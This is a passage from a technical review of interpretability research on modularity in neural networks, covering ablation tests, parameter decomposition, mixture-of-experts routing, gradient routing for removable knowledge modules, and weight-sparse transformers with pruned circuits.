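- An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it, which separates directions that aren't at right angles.

The search adjusts the matrix until a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. The researchers then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, convert the state back and measure performance on both tasks.

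They applied this ablation test to recurrent networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 small tasks. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes every value between −1 and 1.

| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
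|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks after an invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks of this kind lack modules. A random answer would be right about 20% of the time, so a perfect separation would score about 0.8. Choosing the neurons by a learned permutation hardly helped, giving an index of 0.08, but rotation revealed a separation that no choice of neurons had shown.

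In a different experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Only an invertible map separated these two functions into blocks. Removing the motion block cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour block cut accuracy on colour to 56% and left motion at 85%. The single direction that best predicted motion strength accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the networks didn't depend on the information it contained.

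To study language models, Saha and colleagues trained a matrix on pairs of sentences so that paraphrases were close together in a "meaning" block and sentences with the same grammatical pattern were close together in a "grammar" block. They then checked which sentences each block retrieved as nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 XL, with an invertible map, the meaning block found the right grammatical match only about 5% as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block found the right paraphrase about 21% as often as the meaning block did. With a permutation instead, the two blocks did equally well. The abstract describes grammar and meaning as separating under ablation, but Saha and colleagues did not remove anything from a language model.

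Retrieval is a form of decoding, so it doesn't show that the model uses the two blocks separately. It is also unsurprising that permutations fail, because these states come from the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

### Could the search create the modules?

A matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, enough that a search might produce an apparent division that the network itself doesn't have. Testing on new trials rules out a matrix that merely fits the noise in the trials used to find it, but one flexible enough to separate anything could still pass, so Saha and colleagues added other controls.

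| Control | Double dissociation index |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, learned map | 0.261 |
| Random maps with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Maps learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Two overlapping pairs of tasks, best result from any linear map | at most 0.052 |

The overlapping tasks are the most informative because they show that the method can fail to find a division when functions overlap. One pair involved comparing two stimuli presented at the same time and comparing two separated by a delay, which share most of their computation. As with the separable tasks, each task had its own input signal and the search had the same freedom, but it found almost no division.

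Some of the advantage of flexible maps is built into the procedure. In each search, the researchers kept the version that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation, and they started the invertible search from the learned rotation. The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore weaker evidence than the rise from 0.00 to 0.37. The controls with shuffled answers and random maps used recurrent networks, and a similar control with shuffled labels used an image model, so the language results are less well controlled.

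### How both 2026 results can be true

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons dedicated to a subject. But Saha and colleagues found that two functions can be separate in a network where no neurons are dedicated to either, so the subjects could still have separate directions in the state. The successful probe doesn't settle whether they do, since the motion direction was also easy to decode and had almost no effect.

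It is equally possible that subjects don't separate at all. Biology and physics questions both require the model to read English, recall facts and compare answers, so they are more like Saha's overlapping tasks than the separable ones. To find out, someone would have to learn a block for each subject, remove it and test the model on new questions. Saha and colleagues found rotated blocks in language models but didn't remove them. Armstrong and colleagues removed neurons and didn't look for rotated blocks.

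There is some evidence of modularity in narrower topics. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to describe the states of Gemma 2 2B, and grouped features in neighbouring layers that were active together. Switching off the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model give Nigeria's capital when asked for China's. Swaps between countries worked in 96% of cases. With verbs, the success rate was 48% for changing the verb and 23% for changing the operation, such as from past tense to synonym. So some facts about countries seem to have parts that can be switched separately, as groups of autoencoder features rather than neurons, but this doesn't extend reliably to grammar.

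### Taking the weights apart

A block of the hidden state shows where information is, but not which weights process it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, a method called parameter decomposition. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction.

Suppose a layer copies the toy network's rotated state unchanged. Its matrix seems to give each neuron a private wire, but it is also the sum of a colour piece and a shape piece (semicolons separate the rows):

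(1, 0; 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

Keeping only the colour piece changes the red ball's state from (1.41, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which still encodes red but nothing about shape. If the network only has to name the colour on this input, it doesn't need the shape piece.

Infinitely many other sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It trains the pieces to add up to the original weights, and a second network predicts which pieces are needed for each token. Training favours using few pieces at a time. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is wholly or partly removed. To enforce this, the method tries random removals and searches for those that change the output most.

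This last requirement guards against invented modules. Without it, the method could invent a separate module for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining how the network computes them. Under random or adversarial removals, the invented modules for other examples would be partly active and would make the output wrong.

The researchers applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and processing an average token required 205 of them, or 2.1%. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Two rival methods, which approximate the network's layers with large dictionaries of features, kept using more features as their dictionaries grew.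 This is good evidence that the pieces reflect something in the model and not just how many pieces the method had available.

Many pieces had recognisable roles, and some spanned more than one of the model's architectural components. For example, one pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, so studying any single head would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

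The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why hostile removals matter. The original model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces active, the probability rises to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for the most harmful way to switch the other pieces partly back on, it fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 pieces, it fell only to 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but the full model also relies on many others to suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the work on pruned circuits. It could also affect the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, whose training rewards success without any such test.

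The pieces allow some direct editing. The researchers changed the output direction of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but using 947 examples to fine-tune a small add-on achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked the task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to emoticons.

The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did when it was 8% to 12% of the way through training. A short search for harmful removals finds some that change the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long finds some that make them unrecognisable. So some pieces that the method marks as unneeded are safe to remove in most combinations, but not in all.

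## How can a network be trained to divide into usable modules?

Ordinary training doesn't keep a network's parts separate, but a designer can set up the parts before training starts. The most common way is a mixture of experts, which replaces a transformer's MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers use it mainly to save computation, since a model with 14 billion parameters can process each token using only 1 billion of them.

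### One token through the layer

The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a small matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Output | Contribution |
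|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | (2, 0) | (1.29, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | none |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | none |

The layer adds (1.29, 0.24) to the residual stream and skips half of its experts. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token.

The router learns together with the experts, which creates a feedback loop. An expert that starts out slightly better gets more tokens, so it gets more training and improves further, while the others barely change. Codebooks collapse in much the same way. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, report that some of their toy models were prone to ignoring certain experts entirely. They prevented this with the usual remedy, a load-balancing loss:

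L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all n experts

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives a loss of 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.97, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.97 = 3.88. Because fᵢ is computed by counting tokens, it has no gradient, so training reduces the loss by lowering the probabilities of overused experts.

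### Even use does not mean specialisation

A router that assigned tokens at random would use its experts evenly, but no expert would specialise. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured specialisation in models that learned several text-classification tasks at once. They calculated how much of each expert's gradient came from its main task. Load-balancing losses spread the work more evenly but barely changed this share.

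Li and colleagues then gave the router an extra reward for grouping examples whose gradients point in similar directions. For each expert, the reward adds up the gradients of its examples, squares the length of the sum and divides by the number of examples. For example, three gradients might each have length 1, with an inner product of 0.9 between the first two and 0.2 between the third and each of the others. Sending the similar pair to one expert and the third example to another scores 2.9, while either other pairing scores 2.2. With this reward, each expert specialized more in one task, and average accuracy rose by 1.10 points. This modest gain came from changing what the experts shared, which load balancing had not changed.

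*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested modular networks using about 20,000 models. Modular networks did somewhat better than undivided ones but fell far short of networks that were given the correct assignment of examples to modules, especially when the data followed many different rules. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, review these experiments and note that routers trained only to reduce task error often ended up using only a single module. The experiments used small, artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over directly to language models.

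Gendron and colleagues built a system from several complete language models. They trained it to reduce the loss on the combined answer, and also trained the active modules to predict well individually, so that no module could depend entirely on another. The modules became only partly independent, and all still relied to some extent on general mechanisms from their original training. So dividing a network into modules does not determine what each module learns, and training needs some further signal to do that.

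### EMO: one pool of experts per document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) take that signal from document boundaries. To see what a standard mixture of experts learns, they first grouped tokens by the experts the router chose for them. The groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". This divides the work efficiently, but every medical article contains prepositions and names, so processing one requires experts from all over the model.

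EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts:

1. The router calculates each token's probabilities as usual and averages them over the document.
2. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. For every token, the probabilities of experts outside the pool become zero, and the rest are scaled up to add to 1.
4. Each token uses its k most probable experts from the pool.

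In the example above, suppose the document's averages for the four experts are 0.35, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, and d = 3. The pool leaves out expert 2, which was the token's second choice. The token's probabilities for the remaining experts become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so it uses experts 1 and 3.

The experts in a pool must together handle everything in the document, from prepositions to technical terms, and documents on related subjects can end up with similar pools. EMO requires no subject labels, only the assumption that each document keeps mostly to one subject. Some other systems train experts separately on chosen subjects and join them afterwards, so someone has to decide what the subjects are.

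Training with a fixed pool size made the model perform worse at other sizes. When Wang and colleagues fixed the pool size d at 32 in a shorter training run, the model scored 36.6% with 32 experts on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, but 29.6% with 8 experts and only 33.6% with all 128. They therefore drew d at random for each document, from k up to the full number of routed experts. The scores with 8, 32 and 128 experts rose to 33.7%, 37.0% and 38.1%.

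Load balancing also made it harder to restrict each document to its pool of experts. Training software usually calculates the balancing loss on a small batch, which may contain only a few documents. If each document uses only its own pool, the batch will use the experts unevenly, and the loss will push the document's tokens back toward experts outside the pool. EMO counts expert use across all the processors training in parallel, so a chemistry document on one can balance a film review on another. Training was unstable with the usual local count.

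The final model has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and activates 8 per token. It uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. To extract a module for a subject, an engineer runs a few example questions through the model, keeps the experts with the highest average probability in each layer and deletes the rest. A single question was enough if its prompt included worked examples.

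| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

These figures are averages over subjects in MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro. The standard model had the same architecture and training text, so the difference comes from how EMO was trained. The standard model still performed poorly with a better method of choosing experts.

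The complete EMO model pays a small price on most tests:

| Test | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes this as matching the standard model. That is fair for MMLU, but the GSM8K score drops by about a seventh.

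The averages for extracted modules also leave out the "other" category, which contains questions that belong to no particular subject. In the shorter training runs, EMO's modules did worse on these questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues consider this natural for a modular model, since no small group of experts is dedicated to general tasks. They are probably right, but the 1-point loss therefore applies only to users who know their subject in advance.

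Introducing document pools late in training gives part of the benefit. A finished standard model trained with document pools for a final 50 billion tokens scored 38.8% on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with 41.4% for EMO. Fine-tuning a 32-expert module by itself and then putting it back into the full model improved the full model, though not to the level of the module alone.

These tests show that a group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the rest of the model can work without the group, or that removing it would harm only that subject, as a double dissociation requires. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content when a model is used in products for children, but leave this to future work.

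### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Gradient routing is designed for removal. In this method, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, a person decides which training data may change which parts of a network. The network makes its predictions as usual, but a mask m blocks some of the gradients on the way back:

a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × sg[a]

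Here a is an activation and sg is the stop-gradient operator, as in the VQ-VAE. The value of a′ equals a for any mask. But if m is 0, no gradient flows back through a, so the weights that produced a get no update from that example along this path. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the masks let virology texts train only the second and all other texts train only the first. Both neurons can contribute to every prediction, but deleting the second after training should remove mostly knowledge of virology.

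Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients along all but one axis of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, increasing the value on that axis made the model write about California. Training had therefore given a meaning to one of the stream's normally arbitrary axes. The words most closely aligned with that axis also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had blocked gradients only for "California".

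They call this spread to related data "absorption". Their explanation is that once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also reduces errors on similar unlabeled text, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to knowledge that a developer might want to give only to trusted users. Their method, GRAM, keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small module for each restricted subject. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

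A virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only half the time. General text always updates the core, and a fifth of the time general text also runs through one random module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the engineer can remove any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model.

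The baseline was a separate model for each version, trained without that version's restricted texts. For the five versions tested, this took five times the computation of one ordinary training run. GRAM came close to the same results with the computation of a single run. It added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLPs, and the four modules together contain about 200 million stored parameters.

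A smaller test on children's stories gives a sense of how close GRAM comes to the filtered model. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When they kept the module for stories about alien encounters, both GRAM and the filtered model scored 0.99 on such stories. On stories about deadlines, which both models were supposed to lack knowledge of, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of English helps with any story. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained on the restricted subjects, this remaining ability shrank as the models grew.

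With complete labels, however, a simpler method worked about as well. It trains the core on general text, then fits a small add-on for each subject. GRAM had an advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels, scoring 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85. Absorption would explain this, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They also don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning.

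Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed the loss of general ability more clearly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model did as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained about 5% less. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to retrain it to normal performance on biology. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million, so it had probably kept most of its biology knowledge.

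Reinforcement learning may increase the compute needed for training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that each update takes roughly as much compute as training an ordinary add-on of the same size. In some small runs, however, the unwanted behaviour declined only after the reward had stopped rising, so those runs had to be longer.

### Routing for readable neurons

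GRAM's virology module has a known subject, but it is an ordinary MLP inside. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) try to make the individual neurons readable. A mixture of 8 experts with 2,048 neurons each is mathematically the same as one MLP with 16,384 neurons, most of which are zero for any given token. A layer this wide has more room to give each feature its own neuron. Their design, MoE-X, switches off still more neurons by using ReLU inside the experts and routing tokens to the experts with the fewest active neurons.

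Routing is meant to avoid running every expert, so the router estimates how many of each expert's neurons would be active instead of counting them. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from normal distributions, which gives the inputs to its neurons a mean μ and a spread σ. A neuron is active if its input is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024. The router ranks experts with fewer predicted active neurons higher. In tests, its scores tracked the true counts closely.

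Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games so that they could check the neurons against the actual board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons recover the whole board. GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU that rarely outputs exactly zero.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
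| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Standard mixture of experts, GELU | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| The same with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The router is the most original part of MoE-X, but it contributes little. Most of the improvement comes from having experts and using ReLU inside them. ReLU didn't help the dense model, so it seems to need the extra width. The small MoE-X predicted web text slightly worse than a standard mixture of experts, and the medium-sized one predicted it slightly better.

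*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found a similar advantage in existing models not designed to be readable. It compared the neurons of experts with those of dense MLPs across 12 models, using probes that read only a few neurons at a time to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of code. One neuron was often almost enough in the experts, while probes usually needed several in the dense models. Models that used a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

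Size alone doesn't explain the result, since a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters in total also beat a dense model of the same size from the same family. But the comparison favours the experts in one respect, because each expert's probe worked only with tokens the router had already sent to that expert, and this sorting can make a concept easier to detect.

The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues show the same trend. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks with more experts had less superposition, but the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately. This gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

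### A part that runs alone and a part that a person can describe

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages in which each expert had added the most to the residual stream and wrote a one-sentence label for that expert. The model then used the label to pick out new passages where the expert was active, and most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and another dealt with Iranian provinces and districts.

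Herbst and colleagues checked the labels by writing prompts in which a given expert ought to favour a particular word. In most cases, that expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. This is limited evidence because the tested model, OLMoE, uses only eight experts per token, so a place among the eight shows little more than that the router had chosen the expert. They also calculated the contributions instead of testing them by switching experts off.

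Even with a perfect label, the bracket expert could not run alone, because it needs other experts to write the formula. Such narrow roles also help explain why a standard model breaks down when it loses three-quarters of its experts. A biology answer, for example, needs different experts to handle word endings, conjunctions and punctuation as well as biology.

An EMO module for mathematics, by contrast, runs alone as a smaller language model, but "mathematics" describes only the questions it can answer, not how it answers them. GRAM's virology module also has a recognizable subject, and an engineer can remove it cleanly, but it does nothing without the core. To get a module that is both usable and understood, someone could label the individual experts inside an EMO module, switch them off one at a time and check whether the labels predict which answers go wrong.

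## Does removing most of the connections make a network readable?

Routing can make experts more specialised, but each neuron inside an expert is still connected to every number in the hidden state. To follow a calculation from neuron to neuron, an analyst has to check thousands of connections at each step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all of these connections are missing.

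### Sparse weights, activations and routing

A network is sparse if most of its numbers are zero, but this can mean several things.

| Kind of sparsity | What is zero or unused | Does it depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing (mixture of experts) | Most experts, though their weights are not zero | Yes |
| Activations | The outputs of most neurons | Yes |
| Weights | Most connections | No |

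Sparse activations alone can make neurons easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, keeping only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP for each token. A language model described 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict where each neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for neurons from one with the same width. Guessing would give 50%.

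But each of those neurons can still read from and write to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream, so it can slightly affect almost any later neuron. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that sparse weights are the simplest way to rule out this interference, though training with them takes a great deal of compute.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

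Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. If two weights are kept, a row of 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The gradient still covers all four positions, so a removed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number kept, usually over the first half of the run. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000.

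A tight limit on connections should discourage mixed features. Suppose a later layer of the toy network uses both colour and shape. If each has its own number, the layer needs two connections. In the rotated state, colour and shape each depend on both numbers, so it needs four. An ordinary transformer can use either arrangement equally well, but rotating a sparse weight matrix usually replaces its zeros with nonzero values. Sparse weights therefore make the choice of axes in the residual stream matter, which it normally doesn't.

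Removing most of the connections encourages a network to be readable but does not guarantee it. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions.

### Cutting the model down to one task

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

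The search, called pruning, works as follows:

1. Each node gets an adjustable number. The node stays if this number is positive.
2. If a node is removed, its activation is frozen at its average over the training text.
3. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for each node kept.
4. The researchers then look for the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

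As with choosing a code, this choice has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It starts with two neurons in the first MLP. The quote detector is positive on both single and double opening quotation marks, while the quote classifier is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.

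An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. Attention heads compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To update the current token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each available token, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote classifier supplies the value, and the last token's query is always roughly the same positive number.

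Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 4 on the opening quotation mark and 0 on five other tokens. The opening mark gets an attention weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 5), or about 0.92. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the head outputs 0.92 or −0.92. A positive output makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative output with a single one.

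To check that the query could be treated as constant, the researchers held it fixed throughout the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes.

A second circuit led to a prediction about the full model. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should omit the second closing bracket in long nested lists. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models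 of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a small circuit alone, because nobody had fitted the circuit to long lists.

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that seemed simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may be harder to explain.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged across tasks, than those of the dense model with the same loss on general Python code. Deleting a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that circuit's task.

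Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and the model more capable. Longer training also made the model more capable but generally made its circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros leave much of that capacity unused. The researchers expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

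### Starting from a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around this cost by training more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction with bridges, which translate between the hidden states of a dense model and a sparse one. A bridge sits before every attention layer and every MLP. Its encoder converts the dense model's states into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

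The sparse model and the bridges are trained together, using hidden states from a dense model that is already trained. In addition to the usual loss, training penalises translation errors and runs hybrids of the two models, whose predictions should match the dense model's. For example, a hybrid might run the dense model for two layers, translate its state, and finish in the sparse model. The hybrids used in training switch models only once, in either direction.

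In one test, the researchers gave both models code containing a string opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, used the bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's state. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but they cover only two simple behaviours in a four-layer model.

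In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices, then fine-tune the remaining weights. This avoids training a second model. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the model reached a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. The 20.6 million figure excludes the tokens that OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2. The new matrices have only 68% fewer nonzero weights than the originals, so they are far denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

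### Does the full model use these circuits?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two language tasks, but the result was weaker on a third. The circuits also looked readable, but further tests suggested that they did not describe what the full models were doing.

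One test used a nonsense task. After text such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was correct more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is slightly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning should not have found a small circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn.

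Drori also compared what parts of the circuits did before and after pruning.

| Part or behaviour | Full model | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head in the "he" or "she" task | Focuses on the name | Spreads evenly over all tokens |
| A node active on names | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| A node in the question-mark task | Does not identify questions | Identifies questions |

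Another task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name works equally well. The full model wasn't relying on that shortcut, since it was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the mixed-gender sentences, but many of those circuits almost always failed on the same-gender ones.

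### How pruning can create a circuit

A reply to the post suggests that pruning can remove a node that normally cancels out another node's effect. Suppose that after a male name, one node raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, so the full model has no tendency to say "is". If pruning removes only the second node, the remaining circuit does the nonsense task.

Layer normalisation can add to the problem because it rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the next computation. Suppose the full state is (1, 10) and only the first number favours the right answer. Rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks that number to about 0.1. If pruning removes the second number, the first stays at 1 after rescaling, so its influence is ten times larger than in the full model. When Drori kept the full model's scaling factors, circuits with the same accuracy had to be much larger.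 But this fix improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

These failures concern pruning more than sparse training, a distinction Drori also draws. The nonzero weights are the ones the model uses, whatever a search later removes. Earlier studies found that similar searches could make even networks with random weights do well on image tasks. The criticism still weakens the case for sparse training, because the 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from pruning. The bracket circuit is less affected, since its prediction held in the full model.

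Drori's results may also overstate the problem in the original experiments. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task.

### Stricter tests of a circuit

Causal scrubbing is a demanding test of an explanation. It replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with ones from random inputs, and swaps activations that supposedly have the same meaning. If the explanation is right, neither change should matter. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass. They defend replacing activations with averages by arguing that unnatural activations should usually hurt a circuit. But the nonsense task shows that removing nodes can help a great deal, at least when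 they are set to zero.

The reply about cancelling nodes recommends deliberately harmful removals, like those Bushnaq and colleagues used in parameter decomposition. The search for these removals must choose the same ones for a whole batch of examples, so that it can't exploit noise in individual examples. In the nonsense task, the search could restore the node that lowers the score of "is".

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used other safeguards when comparing dense and pruned image models. Each circuit had to reproduce its own model's decisions, including mistakes, and layer normalisation could not scale up the remaining nodes more than it did in the full model. Zhang compared circuits only at equal levels of agreement with their models. Removing 70% to 90% of a trained model's weights and then retraining it made the weights more modular but the circuits slightly larger. The dense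 model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

So removing connections from a finished network doesn't necessarily simplify its decisions. The result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, who limited their language models' connections during training and kept far fewer of them. Drori proposes repeating their comparison with a pruning method that meets a stricter test.

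### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switch off a single weight and record where the model's predictions change in a large sample of text. A language model then writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They do this without pruning or choosing a task in advance.

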